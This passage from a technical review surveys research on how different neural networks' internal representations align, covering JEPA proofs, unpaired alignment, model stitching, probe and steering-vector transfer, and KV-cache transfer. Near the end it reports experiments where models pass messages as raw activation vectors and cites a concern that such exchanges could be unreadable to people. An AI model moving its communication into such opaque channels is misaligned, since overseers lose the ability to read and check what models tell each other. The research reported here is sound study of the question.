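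This theory accounts for similar neighbours but not for equal distances, because the middle layers also keep language-specific details needed to choose the next word. Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similar neighbours from shared coordinates, and found shared coordinates only when the training data contained enough sentences mixing the two languages.

### One training problem in two forms

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which two models differ only by a true rotation. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, inputs that the training procedure treats as related. In their version, training pushes the encoder to give both members of a pair the same embedding, and a second requirement stops it from giving every input the same embedding.

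Their idealised world has finitely many states, which we can think of as scenes. Each modality, such as images or text, shows every scene in a way that identifies it. If h(z) is the embedding of scene z, the encoder minimises the average of

‖h(z) − h(z′)‖²

over positive pairs z and z′. It must also keep its embeddings whitened: the k coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.

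A picture and a caption each identify their scene, so we can rewrite the training problems of the image model and the text model as problems about scenes. If both models use the same positive pairs, these are the same problem. If its solution is also unique up to a rotation, the two trained models can differ only by a rotation. The same holds for any number of modalities. This is the whole proof of what Balestriero and LeCun call the Platonic Representation Theorem. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the solution is unique up to a rotation.

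They prove uniqueness for whitened embeddings under a further condition, called a spectral gap. Whitening fixes the size of the embeddings, so the encoder can lower its loss only by choosing coordinates on which the two members of a pair tend to agree. The best k coordinates are the top eigenfunctions of the operation that averages a function over each scene's partners. Each eigenvalue is the correlation between partners on that function. With the eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on in decreasing order, the lowest possible loss is

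2(1 − μ₁) + 2(1 − μ₂) + … + 2(1 − μₖ)

If μₖ is greater than μₖ₊₁, only one set of k directions achieves this, and the solution is unique up to a rotation. If the two are equal, more than one set does, so two solutions can differ by more than a rotation.

Suppose a world has four equally common scenes: a dog on a beach, a surfer on a beach, a bus in a street and a cyclist in a street. A scene's partner is the same scene with probability 0.5, the other scene in the same kind of place with probability 0.3, and each of the remaining two with probability 0.1.

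| What the coordinate separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Beaches from streets | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| The dog from the surfer | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| The bus from the cyclist | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |

A one-dimensional encoder must separate beaches from streets, so any two such encoders agree up to a change of sign. Two-dimensional encoders can reach the minimum loss of 2.4 in different ways. One may separate the dog from the surfer and put the bus and the cyclist at the same point, while another does the reverse, and no rotation turns one encoder into the other.

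### When the pairs differ

In practice, images and texts come with different positive pairs. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the two models' embeddings, after the best rotation, is at most

(2√2 / δ) · √k · ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ are tables of how often any two scenes form a pair, scaled by how common the scenes are. The norm is the largest factor by which their difference, K₁ − K₂, can stretch a vector. The gap between μₖ and μₖ₊₁ is δ, and the guarantee is much weaker when δ is small.

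For example, suppose the text model's pairs in the four-scene world have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.11 instead of 0.3 and 0.1. The norm is then 0.04 and the gap for one dimension is 0.4, so the bound is about 0.28, compared with a distance of 1.41 between two unrelated embeddings. The actual error is zero, since both encoders still separate beaches from streets. The bound was also loose in 300 randomly generated worlds, where the error never exceeded 18% of it.

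Real observations also contain details that the other modality lacks, such as the lighting in a photograph or the wording of a caption, which Balestriero and LeCun call nuisance. If a positive pair is two crops of one photograph, both have the same lighting, and the encoder can reduce its loss by representing that lighting. If the encoder uses r of its k dimensions for nuisance, the squared error after the best rotation is at least 2r, compared with 2k for unrelated embeddings. Two photographs of one scene, or two people's descriptions of it, share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun call these good views, and they call crops or masked copies of a single observation bad views.

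They argue that next-word prediction resembles training on bad views, because the start of a document and its continuation have the same author and style. This part is a heuristic, not a proof, and they treat it as a prediction to test.

### Training on several captions per picture

For the first test, Balestriero and LeCun used 29,000 photographs with five captions each. They trained the same small text encoder in three ways, all without pictures: on different captions of the same picture, on fragments of a single caption, and by next-word prediction. They then fitted one orthogonal map between each text encoder and DINOv2 on about 1,000 pairs, and searched for the right caption among 1,000 new ones.

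| Training | Right caption first |
|---|---|
| Different captions of one picture | 24.6% |
| Fragments of one caption | 13.3% |
| Next word | 11.8% |
| Next word, on two captions of one picture joined together | 13.7% |

Next-word prediction, the control in the last row, gained little from having two captions of the same picture, so the improvement depends on using the captions as a positive pair.

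They also measured nuisance directly, using the five captions of each picture. In the 32 main directions, the scene explained 0.80 of the embedding for the encoder trained on different captions, 0.66 for the one trained on fragments and 0.61 for the one trained on next-word prediction. For these values, the theoretical minimum errors are 12.6, 22.1 and 25.1. The measured errors were 33.5, 39.4 and 40.3, compared with 64 for unrelated embeddings. The measured errors rank the encoders in the same order as the theory, but even the lowest was more than half the error for unrelated embeddings.

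The large test used texts describing 940 million web pictures and a text encoder with 109 million weights. The table gives the encoder's mutual nearest-neighbour score with DINOv2 on the 1,024 pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues used.

| Text model | Score |
|---|---|
| Good-view JEPA | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
| Next-word prediction, same encoder and texts | 0.111 |
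| Bad-view JEPA, same encoder and texts | 0.088 |

The encoder has less than 1/600 as many weights as Qwen2.5-72B. The result varies between runs. The 0.184 is an average of three runs, and a fourth, with a stronger setting for one part of the loss, scored only 0.121.

Balestriero and LeCun also report that training with good views takes 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction. The JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and the next-word model scored 0.111 after 900 million. But each JEPA sample contained three texts, so the JEPA used only 14 times less text. They did not score earlier versions of the next-word model, which may have reached a similar score with fewer samples.

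The source of the good views matters even more. For each web picture, a captioning program wrote two of the three texts, and that program encodes pictures with CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions. Replacing the program's texts with paraphrases that a language model wrote without access to the picture lowered a smaller encoder's score from 0.107 to 0.060. This weakens the comparison with Qwen, but not the comparison between good views, bad views and next-word prediction, which all used the same texts.

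A test on video varied the positive pairs used to train an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder learned from either different frames of a clip or crops of one frame, and the text encoder from either different captions or fragments of one caption. The alignment score was 0.067 with different frames and different captions, 0.059 with crops and different captions, 0.043 with different frames and caption fragments, and 0.039 with crops and caption fragments. DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops than with the one trained on different frames. Both results fit the idea that models align when their positive pairs do.

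### Captions through one fitted map

If a rotation connects a text encoder to an image encoder, a program that turns text embeddings into sentences should also be able to describe pictures. Balestriero and LeCun trained such a program on text alone, teaching it to rebuild captions from their embeddings after adding random noise to the embeddings. To caption a photograph, they computed its embedding with DINOv2, applied an orthogonal map fitted on picture-caption pairs, and passed the result to the program.

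CIDEr scores a caption by how much of its distinctive wording matches captions written by people. On this measure, the best version scored 0.838 on COCO, a standard set of photographs, using a map fitted on 30,000 pairs from a different set. An earlier version scored 0.668, and a random rotation scored 0.038. Two systems built on CLIP had reached about 0.91.

Comparing the types of map is more informative about the theorem. On the photographs' own dataset, a free linear map did slightly better than the orthogonal one, scoring 0.531 against 0.504. On COCO, the orthogonal map scored 0.802, the free linear map 0.635 and a small neural network 0.585. The free linear map and the neural network had apparently learned peculiarities of the first dataset, while the orthogonal map captured a relation that holds more widely.

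That relation is only approximate. After the rotation, a picture and its caption had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, which is why the captioning program needed so much noise in training. This average is close to Shang and colleagues' figure for vision and language models, but far below the perfect agreement in the theorem.

Balestriero and LeCun also looked for the rotation without any pairs, using a recent method and benchmark from Schnaus and colleagues. They fitted the map on pictures from one half of COCO and captions from the other half, then used it to sort pictures into the 100 categories of ImageNet-100. The right category was among the first five guesses 64.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the language model Qwen3-8B and 20.3% for their own next-word model. Schnaus and colleagues' best reported figure was 56%. On the smaller Flickr dataset, the same approach put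 the right caption first for 16.4% of pictures on average, but results varied widely between runs.

### When every pair shows the same scene

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that the theorem is empty in the case that motivates it. If both members of every positive pair show the same scene, and each member alone identifies that scene, then z and z′ are always equal. The loss is then zero for every function of the scene, and all the eigenvalues are 1, so there is no gap between them.

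In the four-scene world, one encoder could then separate beaches from streets. Another could put the dog and the bus at 1 and the surfer and the cyclist at −1. Both solutions are perfect, but their embeddings are uncorrelated.

Li calculates how far solutions are from being unique up to rotation with 60 states and 8 dimensions. An encoder assigns 8 numbers to each state, 480 in all. Setting the means to 0 removes 8 degrees of freedom, setting the variances to 1 removes another 8, and making every two coordinates uncorrelated removes 28. The solutions therefore form a 436-dimensional set, and the rotations of any one solution cover only 28 of those dimensions. Even after the best rotation, two solutions can have a squared error of 16, the same as two unrelated embeddings. Solutions are unique up to rotation only if the encoder has 59 dimensions, because it then has to use every available direction.

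The theorem's formal statement also allows positive pairs that join different but related scenes, as in the original four-scene example. Li accepts that the theorem isn't vacuous under this reading, but points out that the experiments don't show that the required gap exists.

Li's main argument is short enough to check by hand, and it seems right. It might not apply to real captions, because they don't identify their scenes. If "a dog on a beach" describes two scenes, it links them, and such links can create a gap. Li proves that when this gap exists, an encoder trained on such views is again unique up to a rotation. But captions and photographs leave out different things, so the two models would no longer be solving the same problem. At best, we could hope to bound how much they differ.

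### The Gaussian penalty

Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, also a single-author preprint, finds a different problem. Instead of exact whitening, the experiments used a softer penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun assumed uniqueness for this penalty without proving it, and Xu shows that uniqueness can fail.

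The smallest counterexample has two scenes, each with two variants, such as different lighting. A one-dimensional encoder that ignores lighting produces only two values, which match a bell curve poorly, so its Gaussian penalty alone exceeds 0.417. An encoder that maps the four observations to 1.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.3 has a penalty of 0.303 because variants of the same scene no longer get the same value, but its Gaussian penalty is less than 0.067, so its total penalty is lower. Every best encoder therefore represents some of the lighting. Swapping the two lighting variants within one scene gives another encoder that is just as good but is neither the original nor its mirror image.

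In a second example, Xu adds exact whitening and uses 512 dimensions. An encoder that ignores nuisance has a total loss of about 2.18, compared with 1.27 for one that represents only nuisance, so the best encoders must again keep some nuisance. The amount Xu can guarantee is only slightly over 0.015% of the variation. The example is rather artificial, since two of its 513 scenes make up half the data, which makes a bell curve hard to match. It does not affect the proof that whitening alone gives uniqueness under a gap.

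Nuisance information is sometimes worth keeping. Xu built a task in which the next symbol depended on both the scene and the nuisance variant. An encoder trained with whitening matched the scene more closely than a next-symbol model did, but was much worse at predicting the symbol. When the variant no longer affected the symbol, the whitening-trained encoder predicted it better. An encoder that aligns well across modalities may therefore have discarded information that a user needs.

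### What the objections leave standing

Neither objection changes the measured scores. Balestriero and LeCun themselves say that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly, because the experiments used the Gaussian penalty and most of the image encoders learned from crops. Li agrees that the experiments are evidence that better positive pairs improve alignment, but he doesn't rely on the 42-fold saving because the two models differed in how their data was repeated and in what counted as a sample.

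The objections do rule out the theorem as an explanation of those scores. The result about nuisance is a better candidate because it doesn't require a gap, but it gives only a lower bound on the error. For the two uncorrelated encoders in the four-scene world, that bound is zero while the actual error is as large as possible. Avoiding nuisance is therefore necessary for good alignment but doesn't guarantee it.

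### Symmetry decides whether the map can be found

In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) assume that two models agree on the distances between data points, so a distance-preserving map exists. They ask when unpaired data determine that map. Without pairs, we can measure only the distances within each space and how densely the points fill each region.

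A symmetry of the data is a rearrangement that preserves all distances and densities, such as flipping the colour hexagon. Applying a symmetry and then the true map fits the unpaired data just as well as applying the true map alone. Conversely, if two different maps fit, applying one and then the inverse of the other gives a symmetry. The map is therefore identifiable exactly when the data's only symmetry is the one that moves nothing.

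A sphere shows how much asymmetry is enough:

- If the data cover the sphere evenly, every rotation and reflection is a symmetry, and the map is completely undetermined.
- If they concentrate around one point, we can still rotate the sphere about the axis through that point, or reflect it in any plane containing the axis.
- A second, smaller concentration away from the axis leaves only the reflection in the plane through both centres.
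- A third, smaller still and outside that plane, removes the last symmetry.

Syrota and colleagues prove that almost any distribution lacks symmetry, like the last case, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can remove every symmetry from a distribution, and a small enough change to a distribution without symmetry can't create one. When they tried to recover a known rotation from separate samples, the error was below 5 degrees for the three-bump sphere and stayed large for the even sphere and the single bump.

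If both models represent the same observations in an unknown order, the rotation can be recovered exactly even when the points are drawn uniformly from the sphere, because the distances within a finite sample are almost certainly all different. The symmetry condition matters when the two collections have no items in common, as with a stolen database of unknown documents.

### Distances measured in the data

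Ordinary distances between representations of the same data differ across many networks, because training doesn't restrict how their representation spaces are stretched. Syrota and colleagues instead use the pullback distance, which depends on the decoder, the part of an autoencoder that turns a representation back into data. The pullback distance between two representations is the length of the shortest path between them, where the length of each step is how much it changes the decoded data.

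Suppose one model represents a plain grey picture by its brightness and another by the square root of its brightness. Pictures with brightness 1, 4 and 9 are at 1, 4 and 9 in the first model and at 1, 2 and 3 in the second. The ordinary distances between neighbours are 3 and 5 in the first model but 1 and 1 in the second, so no rotation or rescaling can match them. The pullback distances are 3 and 5 in both, because both decoders produce the same changes in brightness.

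The matching method first compares the distribution of each point's distances to all the others, much as Artetxe and colleagues compared words by their sorted similarities. It then shifts gradually to Gromov-Wasserstein matching and finally trains two small networks to map each space to the other. Syrota and colleagues tested it on variational autoencoders, which keep their representations close to a chosen distribution, called the prior. The table shows how often a test image's own representation in the other model ranked first among 10,000 candidates for the digits and clothing and about 20,000 for the faces. The pair-free methods used two samples with no image in common.

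| Images | Priors | Pullback method | Best other pair-free method | Rigid map fitted on true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | both Gaussian | 96.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| Digits | different | 95.5% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| Clothing | both Gaussian | 71.9% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| Clothing | different | 87.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Faces | different | 81.8% | 75.7% | 99.0% |

For digits and clothing, models with different priors were no longer related by a near-rotation. Even a rigid map fitted on true pairs failed, so no search for a rotation could have succeeded. Between these models, ordinary distances correlated at only 0.71 for digits and 0.61 for clothing, while pullback distances correlated above 0.97. For faces, a rigid map fitted almost perfectly, and the pullback method had less of an advantage.

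Flipping every picture of a face hardly changes the data, because the mirror image of a face is usually another plausible face. This near-symmetry can make the method fail. On 7 of 35 attempts, it matched faces to their mirror images. Gromov-Wasserstein matching alone failed on 10 attempts, and comparing distance distributions corrected three of them.

In another test, Syrota and colleagues aligned two models of gene activity in lung cells that had been trained on different cells. The method found the right cell among 10,000 up to 38% of the time, and the right type of cell about 90% of the time.

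These tests all matched models of the same kind of data. That is a serious restriction, because the method relies on both models sharing one distance between data points, and pixels and words have no obvious common distance. The method also needs both representation spaces to have the same number of dimensions, and its guarantees apply only if the search finds the best possible match.

### Losses that remove the asymmetry

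Contrastive losses push representations towards an even spread over a sphere, and the penalty that Balestriero and LeCun used pushes them towards a Gaussian. Every rotation leaves both distributions unchanged. Syrota and colleagues point out that such losses therefore make pair-free alignment harder. The losses can give two models the same ordinary distances, so that a rotation maps one representation space onto the other, but they also remove the asymmetry needed to identify that rotation.

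Balestriero and LeCun similarly point out that every rotation of a whitened embedding is also whitened, so means and correlations can't determine the right rotation. If the whole distribution is unchanged by every rotation, no other statistic of unpaired data can either. A finite world can't be perfectly symmetric in this way, so some finer structure remains that can help find the rotation.

Trained encoders' embeddings are also far from evenly spread. If they were evenly spread, their mean vector would be close to zero, but in Dar's text embeddings it was large. His method worked even after he removed the mean, so the embeddings must have been uneven in other ways too. The good-view JEPA still had enough asymmetry for the pair-free result on ImageNet-100, despite its Gaussian penalty. Encoders that came closer to these targets would be harder to match without pairs, even if their distances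 agreed better.

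## Moving working parts from one model to another

Similarity scores and retrieval tests compare two models' vectors without running either model on the mapped ones. A harder test is to insert a mapped vector into the second model, continue the computation, and check whether the model produces the right word or recognises the right picture. Fodor and Lepore warned that two things can be similar overall and still differ in the one respect that matters. In this test, such a difference would make the output wrong. Success still doesn't show that all the distances agree, because some directions may have no effect on the second model's output.

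### Stitching networks together

Model stitching, an early test of this kind, joins one network's early layers to another's later ones. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used it on image networks in 2015, and Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak revisited it in 2021. Researchers usually infer that if a simple connecting layer works, the two networks encode information in similar ways.

But the connecting layer might compensate for differences between the two networks. Suppose one network recognises dogs by the shape of their ears and another by the texture of their fur. If we train a connecting layer to make the stitched network give the right labels, it can learn to output the second network's average dog vector whenever the first network has found dog-like ears. The later layers then output the label "dog", and the stitched network scores well although its two halves normally respond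 to different features. A single matrix can do this if the first network already separates the classes cleanly, and a larger non-linear layer can do much more. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) cites recent work by Almudévar and Ortega on how much the result of a stitching test depends on the capacity of the connecting layer.

We can guard against this by fitting the map to the second model's vectors instead of the final labels, restricting it to a simple class such as rotations, and testing it on concepts left out of the fitting. A layer that has memorised the averages of ten classes will fail that last test, because it has no average for an eleventh.

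### Probes, steering vectors and autoencoders

Newer work moves smaller parts than half a network. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). This running vector is the residual stream. Researchers have built several tools that work on it:

- A probe is a direction w whose dot product with the residual stream indicates whether some property is present, such as whether a statement is true.
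- A steering vector is a vector that one adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it answer in French.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a list of thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable.

Probes and steering vectors need different treatment, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose we map the first model's vectors to the second's by multiplying by a matrix M and adding a shift. A steering vector is a difference between two states, so the shift cancels and we only multiply by M. A probe has to keep giving the same scores, so we multiply it by the transpose of the reverse map's matrix.

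For example, let M double the first coordinate and halve the second. The steering vector (1,1) becomes (2, ½), while the probe (1,1) becomes (½, 2). The original probe gives the state (3,4) a score of 3 + 4 = 7. That state becomes (6,2) in the second model, and the new probe gives it the same score, ½×6 + 2×2 = 7. The steering vector and the probe started out identical, but after mapping their cosine similarity is only 0.47. If M were orthogonal, its inverse would equal its transpose and the two rules would give the same answer. Someone who uses one rule for both is therefore assuming that M is close to orthogonal.

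### From small language models to large ones

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. For each pair, they trained two maps together, one in each direction. They trained each map to reproduce the other model's vectors, and added a term to the objective that encouraged the two maps, applied in sequence, to recover the original vector.

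The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token of ordinary web text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small stitched into large | Large stitched into small | Large, via small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
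| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. That seems fair for GPT-2, where connecting the small model's early layers to the larger model's later layers barely hurts prediction. It is generous for Gemma, where the stitched model's loss is 0.92 higher than the large model's, so it typically gives the right token about 40% as much probability. The stitched Gemma model also predicts worse than the small model alone. Yet mapping the small Gemma model's vectors into the larger space and back barely changes the loss (2.53 against 2.52). The map evidently keeps the information the small model uses but doesn't put all of it where the larger model can use it.

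A sparse autoencoder consists of an affine map into a long list of features, a step that sets most of them to zero, and an affine map back. To move one to a larger model, we put the fitted map from the larger model to the smaller one before it and the fitted map back after it. Multiplying the matrices together then gives an autoencoder for the larger model. It works only moderately well, leaving up to 42% of the variation in the larger Gemma model's vectors unexplained, but it is a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, an autoencoder that started this way explained about 90% of the variation after 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This figure includes the computation used to fit the maps but assumes that the small model's autoencoder already exists. For small autoencoders, fitting the maps takes more computation than it saves.

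Across eight classification tasks with the same two models, a probe trained on the smaller model and applied to the larger model's mapped vectors was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another European language, then tested them on 163 prompts that didn't mention any language. The transferred vectors considerably raised the average share of answers in the target language, but the effect varied by language. Some worked about as well as the receiving model's own vectors, while others did almost nothing. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

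Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) claim in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map connects the representations of any two models trained on the same data with the same tokenization. They too moved steering vectors from the 2B Gemma model to the 9B one. In their example, a prompt about spreading confusion led the larger model to write about a new religion. When they added the small model's "dog" vector, it wrote about a dog-catcher, fleas and puppy training.

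Their explanation is that both models draw on one universal list of features and each keeps a different projection of it. As evidence, they took the feature vectors from autoencoders trained on the two Gemma models and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. The error was lower than for random matrices of the same size. This supports a common structure, but only weakly, because random matrices are easy to beat.

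### Rotation against free linear map

All these maps could stretch distances, so the transfers don't test for near-isometry. Chen and colleagues' main experiments include no orthogonal map for comparison, and Bello and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't require one. A fitted map's singular values would show directly how much it stretches different directions, but the studies that compare orthogonal and unconstrained maps mostly report how well each one works.

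The most extensive comparison is in Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). For each word, they mapped the direction in the residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to output that word, rather than mapping the vectors that the model computes for its inputs. To find this direction, they first computed a Jacobian, J, a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when we nudge each number in an earlier layer, averaged over many texts. If u is the vector that the model uses at the end to score a word, that word's direction is Jᵀu.

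Researchers fitted one rotation between each of 56 pairs of language models from different families, using 6,000 words, and tested each rotation on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburettor", so they compared how the vector mapped from the other model and the receiving model's own vector affected about 2,500 other words. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 near the end. An unconstrained linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78 at the same depths, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words scored about zero.

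Murphy and Brostow also found that most of the linear map's advantage comes from rescaling. They rescaled the first model's vectors along their main axes, rotated them, then rescaled them again to match the spread of the second model's vectors. This raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as for the free linear map. The rescaling used only each model's own statistics, so the pairs determined only the rotation. The map between these language models therefore looks like a rotation combined with a modest stretch that we can measure in each model separately.

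They went on to move directions from language models into models that handle pictures.

| Direction moved | Measure | Rotation | Free linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to image generator | new object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | rise in target's score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | rise in target's score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

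Another receiver was Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. Murphy and Brostow added a rotated "elephant minus dog" vector to the left half of a picture of two dogs, and the model reported an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Over many such tests, it named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time.

Qwen3-VL and the image generator had learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. The results in the bottom two rows are more surprising, because the classifiers had learned only to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered categories. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the target category by about 20 relative to the others. But the receiver's own vector has a far larger effect, and related categories also rose about two-thirds as much as the target. The target ranked above all its close relatives 47% of the time, compared with 29% by chance.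 A linear map can't carry very much between these models, and a rotation captures about 84% of what it can.

Even between language models, the agreement is loose. Murphy and Brostow report a similarity of 0.77 after the best rotation, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. If they define similarity in the usual way, a scaled rotation accounts for 59% of the variation (0.77 squared), compared with 16% for shuffled words.

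According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Csiszárik and colleagues found in 2021 that a rotation aligned the later layers of two separately initialised image networks as accurately as a general linear map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares orthogonal and affine maps on language models that had each learned a single language. In all 36 language pairs, the affine map had the smaller squared error but the orthogonal map was better at finding the matching item, by 11 percentage points on average. Both results can occur together because a regression reduces squared error by shrinking its output along directions that it can't predict well. This changes the angles between vectors, and retrieval by cosine similarity depends on those angles.

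### Why a language model's angles aren't arbitrary

The theorem about next-word prediction in the previous section allowed any invertible linear map between two models, because a later layer can undo a stretch. Murphy and Brostow point out that most transformers allow fewer maps, because a normalisation step rescales the residual stream vector to a fixed length before each layer processes it.

Suppose we stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 2 and then normalise to length 1. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) come out unchanged, so any later matrix that undoes the stretch must also leave them unchanged, which makes it the identity. But (1,1) becomes (2,1) before normalising, which points in a new direction, and the identity can't correct that. A rotation avoids this problem because it doesn't change lengths.

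This fixes the angles within one model but, as Murphy and Brostow acknowledge, doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. When they replaced the normalisation step in a small image classifier, rotations did no worse relative to linear maps than before. They suggest, but don't test, that the shared angles come from the relations among concepts in the world, which is the Platonic hypothesis.

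### Reading a concept and changing it

Transferring a probe and transferring a steering vector can lead to different conclusions about whether two models share a concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Within each model, the direction that best detected truthfulness or positive sentiment differed from the direction that best changed it.

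A good probe takes account of noise. If true and false statements differ by the same amount along two directions, but vary much more for other reasons along one of them, the probe works better when it relies mostly on the less noisy direction. For steering, the difference between the model's average states for true and false statements usually works better, because it reproduces how those states differ.

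Sadeghi and Becker then fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text unrelated to either concept. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance accuracy. Transferred steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. If the pattern holds, being able to detect a concept in another model with a transferred probe does not mean being able to change it.

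### Handing over a model's notes on a prompt

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in a store called the KV cache. To process a later token, the layer compares that token's query vector with the stored keys, then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A service that switches to a larger model mid-conversation normally has to process the whole conversation again to fill the new model's cache.

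Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, tried to compute a larger model's key-value cache from a smaller model's. They fitted a separate linear map for each part of each layer on 500 passages of web text, using a formula instead of gradual training. With one layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as input, the maps explained 56% of the variation in the 32-billion-parameter model's keys and 32% in its values. Using several layers as input raised these figures to 79% and 65%.

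The table shows how much of the larger model's accuracy survived on five standard tests. The second column sets guessing at zero.

| Models | Average accuracy kept | Kept above chance | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 88% | 81% | 69% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76% | 66% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 73% | 63% | 18% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44% | 15% | 3% |
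| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 42% | 11% | 2% |

Transferring the cache took between a twenty-fifth and a third of the time needed to process the prompt again, but only the best pair of models could still do multi-step arithmetic nearly as well as before. Accuracy may have dropped most on these problems because a slightly wrong cache has more chances to cause a mistake when an answer takes many steps.

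How well the map fitted its training text was a poor predictor of how well the larger model would perform. The maps from Llama 8B to 70B and from Ministral 3B to 8B each explained 84% of the variation in the keys. Both pairs kept over 90% of the accuracy on a test of choosing the most likely ending to a story. In the reverse direction, from large to small, Ministral kept 93% but Llama kept only 37%.

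The direction of the error matters more than its size. A layer scores a key k by its dot product with a query q. If the mapped key is k + e, the score becomes q · k + q · e. An error at right angles to every query the model uses has no effect, however large, while a small error along a common query direction can redirect attention to the wrong words. Heo and colleagues therefore compared the output of the attention step with what it should have been. Across 12 transfers, this measure correlated at 0.57 with retained accuracy, compared with −0.20 for the quality of the fit. The sample is small, and the measure requires running the larger model anyway.

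Replacing the linear map with a small neural network fixed the two failures, at least on the story-ending test, where retention rose from 68% to 92% in one case and from 59% to 96% in the other. The mapped keys were still inaccurate on that test's text, with a slightly higher squared error than if the map had always output the average key. The larger model worked well anyway, presumably because the errors mostly had little effect on how its queries matched the keys.

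None of this is evidence of near-isometry. Heo and colleagues mainly compare linear maps with non-linear ones, not with orthogonal ones. Each of their maps also has to discard most dimensions, because it combines keys or values from one or more whole layers to produce those for one small part of a layer.

### Good matches with no effect

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a non-linear map between the middle layers of different language models. For three pairs of models that process text from left to right, the closest of 20 candidates to a question's mapped vector was the correct one 45% to 50% of the time. For a fourth pair, whose receiving model processes text in both directions, accuracy was at the chance level of 5%.

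He then inserted the mapped vector into the receiving model while it answered an otherwise empty prompt, and checked whether the answer resembled the original question. For one pair of models, it did in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the vector for a different question. For the other two pairs, no answer resembled the question. Even the successes were vague; for example, after receiving the vector for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

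The study is too small to show which architectures allow this kind of transfer. Its 30 trials used ten questions three times each, and the positive result was barely statistically significant. Both failures involved the same receiving model, a compressed version of Mistral-7B. One author ran the study, and AI agents did most of the coding, analysis and writing. Still, it is a useful example of retrieval succeeding where insertion fails. Cárdenas Piepereit also notes the risk that, if this kind of transfer ever works well, nobody could read the messages two models exchanged in this form.

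Marincat studied models that had learned to send such messages. He trained groups of four copies of a small language model to solve chained arithmetic problems on 17 numbers. Each copy saw one part of the problem and passed its running result to the next as a pair of 896-number vectors. Within a group, all messages that stood for 5 were interchangeable.

This worked perfectly in both directions between one pair of groups that had started from the same random weights, and partly between another such pair. It failed in all 26 directions between groups with different starting weights. Marincat then fitted maps between the groups' messages on nine of the 17 numbers and tested them on the other eight. On average, the receiving group gave the right answer 36% of the time with an orthogonal map, 20% with an affine map and 10% with a non-linear one, compared with about 6% by chance.

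The more freedom the map had, the worse it did, much as with the smaller dictionaries for word translation. The failure may also be due more to the test than to the groups. Nine numbers give roughly nine distinct messages, which determine a map along at most eight directions once we subtract the mean. If the 17 messages point in 16 different directions, nothing learned from nine of them could place all the others correctly. For the numbers used in fitting, the orthogonal maps were right over 99% of the time on average, even at places in the chain left out of the fitting.

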